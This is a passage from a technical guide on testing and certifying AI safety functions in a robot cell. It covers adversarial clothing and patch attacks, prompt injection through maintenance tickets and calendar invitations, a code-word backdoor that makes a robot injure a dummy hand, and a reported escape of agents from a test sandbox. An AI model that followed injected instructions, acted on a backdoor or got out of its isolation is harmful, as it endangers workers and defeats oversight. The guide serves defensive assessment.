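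The certificate also has practical limits. The program estimates the 99 per cent share from a sample of copies. To be 95 per cent confident of it, the program needs about 300 copies that all give the same result, by the same formula as for entries without a miss. At 10 images a second, the cell's computer would have to run the network 3,000 times a second. The noise also hides details that the network needs to recognise people.

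Other certificates exist for patches, for instance with methods that mask each part of the image in turn. They assume a maximum patch size, which an attacker wearing a whole outfit can exceed. A tester should therefore record the permitted change next to every certificate and compare it with the attacks from the threat analysis, because some attacks, such as the printed jacket, will usually fall outside it.

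### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Attacks that work on a researcher's network do not always work on a finished product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent car models. They rebuilt three published attacks and computed the patterns on two freely available networks, because the cars' own software was secret. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Not every car recognised both signs, so the team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network, three times each.

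Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car model. The published rates were a poor guide to these results. One of the successful attacks had a rate of 18.9 per cent in its original paper, while an attack with a published rate of 89.8 per cent failed against every car.

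This is partly because three of the four models keep detected signs in memory. When the team showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still reacted to it as they drove past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of ten independent moments has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding at all ten. The memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a nonexistent sign, because one success is enough. When Wang and colleagues included the memory in their calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the published figures of about 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

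The low overall rate is encouraging, but it does not prove the cars are secure. Three failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent. The attackers also did not adapt their patterns to the cars. An attacker who owned one of these models could keep trying patterns until the display stayed empty.

The robot cell can use the same kind of memory. If a single detection stops the robot until somebody confirms that the cell is empty, an attacker's jacket must prevent detection in every image taken as the attacker enters. Testers should therefore count how many complete entries succeed rather than multiply success rates for single images, because a jacket that works in one image is likely to work in the next.

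### The newest attacks on person detectors

Clothing attacks have advanced considerably since the first printed patches. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) composed camouflage clothing from small tiles and optimised both the tiles and their arrangement. The result looks like ordinary camouflage, so a colleague on the factory floor might not notice it. In simulated scenes, the attack success rate averaged 86 per cent across detectors. Clothing computed for one version of the YOLO detector also worked against others, with success rates from 63 to 97 per cent in the examples the paper highlights.

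Distance makes a large difference, and so does the control:

| Distance from the camera | Optimised clothing | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% undetected | 16.8% undetected |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% |

At 9 metres, about half of the apparent success might have occurred with any camouflage. But in a robot cell, the camera is often only a few metres away. The team also made real clothing and reports success rates above 90 per cent from most angles, but does not state in the main text how many people or images this involved.

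Using a thermal camera does not reliably protect a person detector from attack. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), people in specially designed clothing evaded a thermal detector in 80 per cent of cases indoors and 77 per cent outdoors, compared with 7 and 8 per cent in ordinary clothing.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothing to fool detectors that use both normal and thermal cameras. They printed a pattern on the fabric for the normal camera and stuck thin aluminium film on other areas for the thermal camera. They filmed five volunteers in 116 videos, from all sides and from 2 to 15 metres away, then fed 5,220 pairs of images to several detectors. The wearers escaped detection 61 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 20 per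 cent in ordinary clothes.

Their simulations also show that testing a defence only with an attack designed for another system can make it look stronger than it is. A pattern designed against a single system that merges the two images fooled a pair of separate detectors only 1 per cent of the time, but a pattern designed against several systems together fooled the pair 96 per cent of the time.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

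When a car is moving, each wrong decision changes what its camera records next, so errors can build up. Testers can observe this only in a *closed-loop* test, where the system's output controls the car or its simulation. According to *AD²* (2026), researchers had done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on systems that handle the whole driving task.

Fernandez and colleagues tested three driving systems based on vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action. In a simulated scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, they put a one-square-metre pattern on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. On a simulated motorway, they put a larger pattern on a billboard to try to make the car turn right into a concrete barrier. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of images, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without the pattern.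 These are rates of bad recommendations, not of collisions. The errors typically lasted for six to eight images in a row, at half-second intervals, so ignoring an occasional outlier would not have helped.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) uses a measure closer to what an attacker wants, counting how often the victim's car is led to a destination the attacker chose. The attacking car drives ahead of the victim and shows patterns on a display, changing them as the victim reacts. In simulation, it succeeded on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. The attack obeys traffic rules and causes no crash, so a test that counted only collisions would have recorded no failures.

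### Robust accuracy and its price

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under the strongest attack that testers have found within a stated limit. It is still very low for person detectors faced with adversarial clothing. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the best of nine defences reached an average precision of about 6 per cent with the detector Faster R-CNN and 7 per cent with another, FCOS. Average precision combines missed people and false detections in one score, where 100 per cent is perfect. These figures probably overstate the defences' robustness, since the team adapted its pattern to only two of the nine.

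Image classifiers do better when the attacker may make only faint changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the best networks in 2024 classified about 74 per cent of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. They reached about 94 per cent on unaltered images, while networks without protection against such attacks exceed 99 per cent. The protected networks therefore make roughly six times as many errors in normal use. In a safety function, these extra errors could do more harm than the attacks the protection prevents.

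Defences differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested simulated people in clothes with a random pattern, where the unprotected Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 88.5 per cent. A defence that finds and removes suspicious areas reduced this to 48.5 per cent, perhaps because it also removed parts of the people. Several other defences barely reduced precision but gave almost no protection against the attack. The adversarially trained detector did better than the unprotected one, at 93.7 per cent. This may reflect other differences in its training, and the same kind of detector is known to be weaker on small objects, such as people far from the camera. Nobody can therefore assume that they know how making a detector more robust will affect its accuracy.

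### Reporting both results

A report on the robot cell could look like this, with invented figures:

| | Chance failures | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the network | No misses in 30,000 entries | 12 of 50 jackets prevented the stop signal |
| Result for the whole cell | The robot stopped every time | The scanner stopped the robot every time |
| Permissible claim | The network misses at most 1 in 10,000 people, with 95% confidence | This team found no jacket that defeats the cell |
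| Conditions | 2,000 workers in 25 factories, all shifts, one year | Copy of the network, four people, 20 working days |
| Control | Door contacts recorded every entry | Ordinary and random jackets never prevented the stop signal |
| When to repeat | The network, the camera or the work changes | The same changes, or somebody publishes a better attack |

The result for the whole cell needs its own row because the scanner can hide a weak network.

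Any single score hides information that managers and customers need, though they often prefer one. The network in the table detects 99.99 per cent of people in normal use and 76 per cent of those in attack jackets, an average of 88 per cent. Another network that detects 98 and 78 per cent has the same average but misses 1 person in 50 in normal use, 200 times as many as the first. Weighting the two figures by how often each condition occurs would require the frequency of attacks, which nobody knows.

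The results also lead to different repairs. If the network misses too many people in normal use, the builder can collect more images of situations where it fails, or reduce how often people enter the cell. If one jacket defeats the whole cell, more images of ordinary workers will not help, and the builder needs a protective device that the jacket does not affect. The robot should not run next to people until that device is in place.

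## Applications built on language models and agents

The camera network in the robot cell has one kind of input and one job, so testers can describe the situations it must handle. Many newer applications use a general-purpose model instead. A *large language model* continues a text with likely next words, which lets it answer questions, write plans and operate programs without special training for each task. An *agent* is software that uses such a model to choose actions and carries them out through other programs, for instance by sending a message or changing a setting. If one of those programs controls a machine, text that the model reads or writes can lead to an injury.

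### What differs from a single-purpose network

Applications built on language models accept open-ended inputs. In one morning, a maintenance assistant might receive a fault report in Polish, a photograph of a gearbox and a complaint unrelated to maintenance. Testers can list every combination of five postures and four lighting conditions, but they can't list everything people might write.

Unlike the camera network, a language model can also give different answers to the same input, because developers usually build in some randomness. Suppose a ticket leads to a dangerous proposal 1 time in 50. A tester who tries it ten times has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the problem, and needs about 150 tries for a 95 per cent chance.

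The model often runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier may replace it without the builder noticing. The builder's test results then apply to a model the cell no longer uses. Running a fixed version on site avoids this.

Finally, an agent works in several steps, and each step can look harmless even if the sequence is dangerous.

### Instructions and data in one channel

An application sends the model a single text, the *prompt*, which contains both the developer's instructions and the material to work on. In a *prompt injection*, the model treats words in the material as instructions. An attacker can do this without access to the application by putting the words in a document, email or web page that the model will read. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,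 gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data separately, so the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which parts are data and training the model to give priority to the developers' instructions. Blocking known phrases helps little, since attackers can always rephrase. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

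Like an attack that uses a pattern printed on a jacket, prompt injection requires no bug in the program, but the attacker can write an ordinary sentence instead of computing a pattern.

### From a maintenance ticket to a moving arm

Suppose the builder adds an assistant to the robot cell. It reads maintenance tickets, which staff and outside contractors submit through a web portal, and it can change the robot's settings. An attacker with a contractor's account submits a ticket about a jerky axis and adds text that looks like a work instruction to raise the speed limit for a test. The assistant treats this text as part of its task and raises the limit.

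The arm now takes longer to stop than the builder assumed when setting the laser scanner's boundary. As with the speed optimiser, a person can reach the arm while it is still moving, even though the scanner sends its signal on time.

A ticket written in good faith could have the same effect. A technician might write that the noise disappeared at full speed, without mentioning the temporary fence that was in place during the trial. If the assistant treats full speed as the recommended setting, the next person to enter is in the same danger. The cause tree therefore needs a new event, "the assistant changes a safety-related setting", with one accidental and one deliberate cause. An assistant with this access cannot be classed as usage level D, even if it has no connection to the stop circuit.

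### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated a similar chain of events with Google's Gemini assistants in a home. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked the assistant about upcoming appointments, the title became part of the conversation. After another ordinary remark from the user, the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The attackers needed only standard equipment and the user's email address.

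The team demonstrated 14 scenarios, including deleting appointments and streaming video of the user. Google had already separated the assistant's components, so the calendar component could not start the home-control component. However, a central model read the calendar component's output, including the injected text, and then started the home-control component itself. Other systems that separate agents but let them exchange free text can have the same weakness.

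To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard. They rated 73 per cent of the threats between high and critical, although their written list gives 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. With a set of recommended defences, they lowered all the ratings to between very low and medium, but they did not repeat the attacks against those defences. The new ratings are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, and it came to 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the five scores not already at the maximum, for instance because an attacker prepares faster than assumed, would return the threat of opened windows to high risk.

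The team informed Google in February 2025. Before publication, Google introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text.

### How often injections succeed

The success rate of injection attacks depends heavily on the application. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. In a system that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If each attempt had the same independent 17.8 per cent chance, almost every series of 200 would include a success. Evidently, some situations withstood every attempt while others failed early, so an average rate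 can understate the risk in the weaker ones.

Later models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026). No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

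This is progress, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, finding no successful injections would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent, and attackers don't choose their attempts at random. A company might accept such a rate for an assistant that drafts emails. If the assistant can change a robot's speed, the builder should assume that an injection will eventually succeed and make sure that it cannot hurt anyone.

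### Keeping the safety limits out of the model's reach

In a safer design, the model only proposes an action. A conventional supervisor program checks the proposal against fixed limits, and a person confirms any dangerous step. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, if a contractor may report a fault but not change a robot's speed, an assistant reading the contractor's ticket may not change it either. This stops the attack even if nobody recognises the malicious text. The conventional program must enforce the rule, because an injected instruction could override a permission that exists only in the prompt.

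For the robot cell, the division of work could look like this:

| What the assistant proposes | What the conventional program does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise tickets or look up a manual | Gives read-only access | Nothing |
| Lower the robot's speed | Checks the value and makes the change | Receives a message |
| Raise the speed within the assessed limit | Checks the resulting stopping distance and that the robot is at standstill | Confirms at the cell |
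| Raise the speed limit or change the monitored floor area | Always refuses | A safety engineer makes any change without the assistant |

The program has to check the final state of the machine, not just the size of each change. If it only limited each increase to 5 per cent, ten increases in a row could raise the speed by 63 per cent. It also has to check settings in combination, since a heavier load and a higher speed might each be acceptable alone but together make the stopping distance too long.

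Filters for harmful language cannot replace these checks. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction without harmful words can still cause a dangerous movement. For example, "Bring the crate to the other table quickly" would pass any such filter, even if a worker is standing in the shortest path. They recommend checking planned actions against physical constraints and adding hardware safeguards.

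Limits on values also fail to prevent some hazards. The assistant might restart the cell at a permitted speed while a technician is repairing the arm. The technician prevents this the same way as before AI, by padlocking the main switch in the off position and keeping the key.

### The principles for industrial control

Official advice goes in the same direction. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) appeared on 3 December 2025, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The document is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, such as waterworks, but most of it applies equally to a factory. It has four principles:

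1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider whether AI is the right solution for the task, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Set up governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and thorough tests.
4. Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the system.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They do not object to language models elsewhere in a company. They describe predictive models as typical near the machines and language models as typical in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An assistant that summarises tickets fits this description, unlike one that changes robot settings.

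CISA and its partners prefer connections in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent inbound access to the plant. In the robot cell, a strict one-way connection would have prevented the attack through the ticket. A technician would then have to enter every approved change by hand, which is little extra work if there are only a few a day.

Where AI influences control directly, the agencies advise caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell whether the assistant or a technician changed the speed.

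Several recommendations concern suppliers, who increasingly build AI into industrial devices. Contracts should require them to disclose AI features, state where the models run, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control when AI features are on. A builder could also require suppliers to announce model changes in advance, since the other terms would still let them replace the model without notice.

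The document sets no pass thresholds for tests and acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the safety standards these environments require. It is most useful for deciding where to place a model and what to require from a supplier, and much less useful for proving that the resulting system is safe.

### Why confirmation weakens with habit

The agencies also recommend keeping people involved in important decisions, but this protection can weaken over time. Suppose the assistant in the robot cell submits 40 changes a day to the shift supervisor for approval, and 1 in 2,000 is dangerous. The supervisor then sees a dangerous proposal once every 50 working days on average. Checking each proposal for two minutes would take 80 minutes a day. After a few weeks of harmless proposals, the supervisor will probably approve them at a glance, but the log will still record each approval as a human decision.

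Reliance on AI can also make people worse at checking it. CISA warns that operators may miss safety-related information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. False alarms add to their workload and distract them. Nassi and colleagues are similarly sceptical about home users. They recommend a countdown with a cancel button only as a last resort and don't lower their risk ratings for it, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

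To keep confirmation meaningful, the builder can have the conventional program handle all the routine cases. The supervisor may then have to decide only once a day, and is more likely to notice an unusual request. The screen should show consequences that the conventional program has calculated, such as "stopping distance rises from 0.8 to 1.3 metres", rather than the model's own summary, which the injected text may also have influenced.

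The builder can also measure how well supervisors check the system's proposals. Testers add dangerous proposals that the system will never carry out, and count how many the supervisor approves. If the supervisor approves 3 out of 30, the safety case should assume that supervisors will approve at least one in ten dangerous proposals. Supervisors who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual, so the share they approve in normal use may be higher.

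### Robots driven by language and vision models

In some robots, a general-purpose *vision-language-action model* controls the movements directly. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and produces commands for the arm. It does not produce a separate list of detected people for a monitor to check, so safety has to come from limits on the commands and from independent sensors.

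Early vision-language-action models often failed even without an attacker. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a test that varied the lighting, camera position, objects and wording of the instructions. On average, seven models completed 12.4 per cent of the attempts at the easiest of four tasks and 0.5 per cent at the hardest.

Attacks can make these systems much less reliable. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a real robot arm running OpenVLA, a freely available model, on two tasks. The arm attempted each task 50 times with a printed adversarial pattern in its workspace and 50 times without it. With the pattern present, the success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent in one task and from 58 to 8 per cent in the other. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the arm also failed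 28 and 42 per cent of the time without the pattern.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack that uses an added object instead of a flat pattern. In simulation, the attack reduced task success by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent, and in more complex scenes only about 2 per cent of task attempts still succeeded. The paper reports that the attack transferred to a real two-armed robot at a rate of 81.4 to 82.2 per cent.

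*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes the controls needed to test a patch attack. In its OpenVLA experiments, the failure rate was 23.5 per cent without a patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary one. Optimised physical patches raised it to 79.3 per cent, although the attackers had no access to the model's inner workings. About half of these failures might therefore have occurred with an ordinary patch.

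These experiments mostly measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it endangered anyone. In a demonstration on a real arm, the patch from *Hidden in Plain Sight* made the robot stop moving a slice of bread and stay still. Standstill is the safe state in the robot cell, but the arm resumed its task as soon as somebody removed the patch. A worker who walks up to the motionless arm to find the fault could be hit if the patch falls off. The controller should therefore treat an unexplained standstill as a stop and cut the power until a person restarts the robot. The attackers also chose the robot's action in advance, and another attacker might choose a more dangerous one.

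Language models can also plan a robot's work step by step while conventional software controls the movements. *Исследование* (Открытые системы, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers at Binghamton University in the United States secretly trained such a model to respond to a code word. When a command contained the word, the robot injured a dummy hand instead of cutting an apple. This backdoor works like the emblem on the shirt, but is triggered by a spoken word.

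The researchers' defence is a second language model that checks each step of the plan against the robot's surroundings. It may catch errors that fixed limits would miss, such as a plan to cut the wrong object. But it could share weaknesses with the first model, particularly if both were built from the same pretrained model. A conventional device that stops the blade whenever a hand is near would work regardless of what anyone told the robot.

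### Measures over whole sequences of actions

Judging an agent by its final result can hide dangerous steps along the way. An assistant might repair a fault successfully after briefly switching off the scanner. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, therefore propose recording the complete sequence of an agent's actions. Four of their measures are particularly relevant to safety:

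| Measure | Definition | Threshold in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | Share of actions that break a stated safety rule | At 20% or more, the system is unsuitable for deployment |
| Interruptibility | Share of stop signals after which the agent halts cleanly | Top grade from 80% |
| Override success | Share of human corrections that the agent applies | Top grade from 80% |
| Confirmation-gating | Share of high-impact actions that wait for confirmation | Below 80%, the oversight grade is at most 1 out of 4 |

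The definitions are useful, but the thresholds are far too lenient for a machine that can injure someone. An agent that ignores one stop signal in five would get the top grade for interruptibility. The unsafe-action rate also falls as tasks get longer. An agent that performs one unsafe action in every 100-action task has a rate of 1 per cent, which also earns the top grade. Testers should therefore also count the share of tasks with at least one unsafe action. Raza and colleagues exclude robots and real-time control from their framework's scope and acknowledge that it still needs validation in practice.

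They suggest that such measures can support a functional safety analysis under TR 5469. For the robot cell, the most useful figure would be how often the conventional program has to block the assistant. If the assistant proposes 20 changes a day and 1 per cent of them exceed a limit, the program would act about 73 times a year. That is well above once a year, so the measure under IEC 61508 would be the safety function's dangerous failures per hour. A fault that disabled the program for a week would let through one or two dangerous changes on average. During a prompt injection, however, every proposal could be dangerous, so the builder should not use a low measured rate to justify a less reliable program.

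Testers check interruptibility by sending the agent stop signals at random moments, including while it is waiting for another program. After 300 clean halts in a row, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails to halt at most 1 per cent of the time. An emergency stop needs much stronger assurance than this, and must cut a robot's power without involving the agent. The test should also cover commands the agent has already sent to other machines and settings that take effect after the restart, because cutting the power cancels neither.

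Testers usually run agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep their actions away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August account by the independent evaluator METR. Testers must therefore also test the isolation itself. For the robot cell, they could put a dummy controller on the factory network outside the sandbox and check whether any command from the agent reaches it. They should do this with the arm's power off, before connecting the agent to a copy of the real controller.

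## Certifying the system and keeping approval valid after changes

Once the builder of the robot cell has a hazard analysis, data records and test results, someone has to decide whether the robot may run next to people. The reasoning behind that decision belongs in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An approval applies only to the cell as the assessor examined it. Software updates, new work habits and new attacks can undermine the approval, so someone has to maintain it for as long as the cell runs.

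### A short safety case for the robot cell

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual form of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, *evidence* is the test results and other facts that support it, and the *argument* is the reasoning that shows why the evidence is sufficient. In the model wording from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top claim covers a defined scope and the system's whole life, so "the network is safe" would be too vague.

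If both the network and the laser scanner can stop the robot, the top claim could be: "In this hall and at the assessed speed, the stop function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, for as long as the cell operates." That rate is the upper limit for SIL 2 and for performance level d, which *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) gives as the common target for collaborative robots. Counting missed people as dangerous failures under this limit is still only a convention.

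The argument is that the scanner detects everyone except a few people kneeling behind the pallet, that the network detects nearly all of those, and that the cell runs the software the testers examined. It needs four supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner stops the robot in time for anyone it can detect | The scanner's certificate, repeated stopping tests on site | A faster robot or worn brakes |
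| Someone kneels hidden from the scanner in at most 1 of 100,000 entries | Counts from video and door contacts | A new rack with low shelves |
| The network misses at most 1 in 1,000 of these people | 3,000 independent staged entries without a miss | Retraining, a new camera |
| The cell runs the tested network and settings | Signature checks, a failed attempt to load an altered file | A stolen signing key |

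The last row is security evidence, and the other claims depend on it. The 3,000 entries show how one parameter file performs. If an intruder replaces that file, the test report still looks perfect but no longer describes the network in the cell. Similarly, the scanner's certificate becomes almost worthless if an intruder raises the robot's speed. Britain's National Protective Security Authority therefore calls a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security (*Security-informed safety*, 2023). *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) had already examined how security affects an existing safety case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) reports that guidance on writing a joint safety and security argument remained scarce, and offers a framework for one.

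The case also has an unresolved *defeater*, the safety engineering term for a reason why a claim might be false. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. In the cell, the claim is that the network detects people behind the pallet, where the scanner cannot, and the defeater is that they might be wearing a jacket crafted to evade detection.

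Gohar and colleagues propose recording each doubt on a standard card. The card lists who raised the doubt and how, which version and component it concerns, how serious it is, what the builder has done about it, what risk remains and what events should prompt a new review. The researchers derived 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers and tried the card on two systems, but have not yet studied whether it helps engineers in practice.

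A well-kept card can also make an unsolved problem look solved. An assessor should not accept the jacket as a remaining risk, because a second scanner on the other side of the pallet would remove the blind spot. Until the builder installs the second scanner, the pallet has to be removed or the robot has to stay behind a fence.

Such doubts are cheapest to resolve early. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, observe that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want engineers to develop it alongside the design. A builder who notices the blind spot on a drawing can move a pallet, which may avoid having to buy 1,000 scanners after delivering 1,000 cells.

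### Who may assess it, and what a certificate covers

The maker's own engineers know the cell best, but they are also under pressure to meet a delivery date. IEC 61508 therefore requires assessors to be more independent at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 2, an independent person may be enough for a familiar design, while new technology is a reason to use an independent department. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. EU law can require a notified body regardless of the SIL.

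An assessor who signs a certificate confirms that a specific version of the system met specific criteria for one use on a given date. For the robot cell, the certificate should therefore list the parameter file's hash, the camera, the maximum speed and the assumed share of kneeling workers. It does not cover the next version or a hall with different lighting, and it does not guarantee that the network makes no errors. A voluntary certificate does not replace a legally required conformity assessment.

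### The joint TÜV programme and TRUSTIFAI

The TÜV organisations are testing companies best known in Germany for inspecting cars. On 26 November 2026, their association, TÜV-Verband, announced in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that their first joint certification programme for AI will start regular operation in 2027. In September, the association had promised it for the end of 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*.

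The programme comes from TÜV AI.Lab, which the companies founded in 2023. Customers can choose among three checks, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes:

| Check | What the assessors examine | Possible use for the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements, for AI outside the high-risk category | A network that only counts finished parts |
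| AI Risk Coverage | Risks of the specific use and how the provider limits them, from documents and site visits | The hazard analysis and the safety case |
| AI Assurance | Selected properties as well, through tests, such as resilience to unexpected inputs | The network's detection of people |

The three pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. According to Hesse, the pilot phase is over and its lessons will go into the final criteria. A builder therefore cannot yet compare those criteria with the cell's safety case. Police work and care have little in common with stopping a robot arm, so the pilots are weak evidence that the checks suit safety functions. Resilience to unexpected inputs does not necessarily include resilience to attacks that adapt to the defence, so a customer should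 ask about this before signing.

TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, the Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, already offers certification. Ten days after the German association's September announcement, TRUSTIFAI's managing director said in a press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), that companies need not wait for future programmes or finished standards. Customers can start with an analysis of what is missing, continue with technical inspections and finish with a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA.

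The main difference is that the Austrian scheme includes testing of the finished product from the start, whereas the German programme includes it in only one of three checks. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues described the Austrian certificate as the only one on the market that covered both the quality of the product and its development. The scheme has also widened its scope. Its first catalogue appeared in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* by Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), and a reviewer noted that it was limited to areas such as supervised learning and low-criticality uses. By September 2025, TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) was presenting its framework for safety-critical applications. The press release mentions numerous projects but gives no figures, so a robot builder should ask how many of them involved functions that protect people.

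Individual TÜV companies also have their own certification marks. According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, one of the first uses for TÜV SÜD's mark is autonomous transport vehicles in factories and warehouses. "Low risk" is a legal category here, and a heavy vehicle in that category can still seriously injure someone.

### Whether outside assessment is worth paying for

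The organisations that recommend independent tests also sell them. Jürgens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, reports that the TÜV companies stand to earn a lot from the EU's rules. Their association, the TÜV-Verband, states in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), that it lobbied on the Digital Omnibus from the perspective of testing bodies. It promotes its new programme with a survey of 1,009 people, in which 55 per cent trusted independent testing organisations most to check AI and 6 per cent trusted the manufacturers most. The survey measures the organisations' reputation, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether their tests find dangerous faults.

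Companies still have good reasons to pay for an assessment. Outside assessors do not share the maker's deadline, and they see the same mistakes in many companies. TÜV Austria's auditors, for example, often found test data that had leaked into training, a mistake that a development team easily overlooks in its own work.

On the other hand, the maker chooses and pays the assessor and can go to a more lenient one next time. An outside assessor may also spend only a few days with a system that the developers have known for years. Testing capacity is another problem. In *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt*, TÜV-Verband complains that testing bodies can get the necessary accreditation much faster in some EU countries than in others.

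For the robot cell, an outside assessment makes the most sense before the first delivery, especially if the safety case depends on the network. An independent department can then handle routine updates under rules that the outside assessor has approved. The people who advised the builder on closing gaps should not decide on the certificate, because they would be judging their own advice. Customers should ask for the full report, since a seal on the machine does not show which claims the assessor tested.

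### When a patch cannot wait for the safety tests

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the software that decodes the camera's video. The security team is right to want the patch installed within days, because an intruder may get into the cell while it is unpatched. The safety team is also right to want to repeat its tests first, because a change in the decoder could delay images or alter what the network receives, and the network may then fail to recognise people.

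If each staged entry takes two minutes, 3,000 of them take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Repeating them after a monthly patch would take testers 1,200 hours a year for one claim. Few companies would do this for long, so most would install patches late or skip the tests.

The conflict is worse if a supplier runs the model, because the owner then cannot freeze the certified configuration, as Lee and colleagues point out.

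**Safety parts should be kept separate from parts that change often.** With a second scanner covering the floor behind the pallet, the safety case no longer needs the claims about hidden workers and the network. The builder can then patch or even retrain the network after checking that it still cannot block or delay the scanners' signals and still meets the requirements for its lower usage level. The camera unit in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* benefits from the same separation. It uses a publicly released pose-detection network without retraining, a choice that a builder would find hard to justify inside a stop function.

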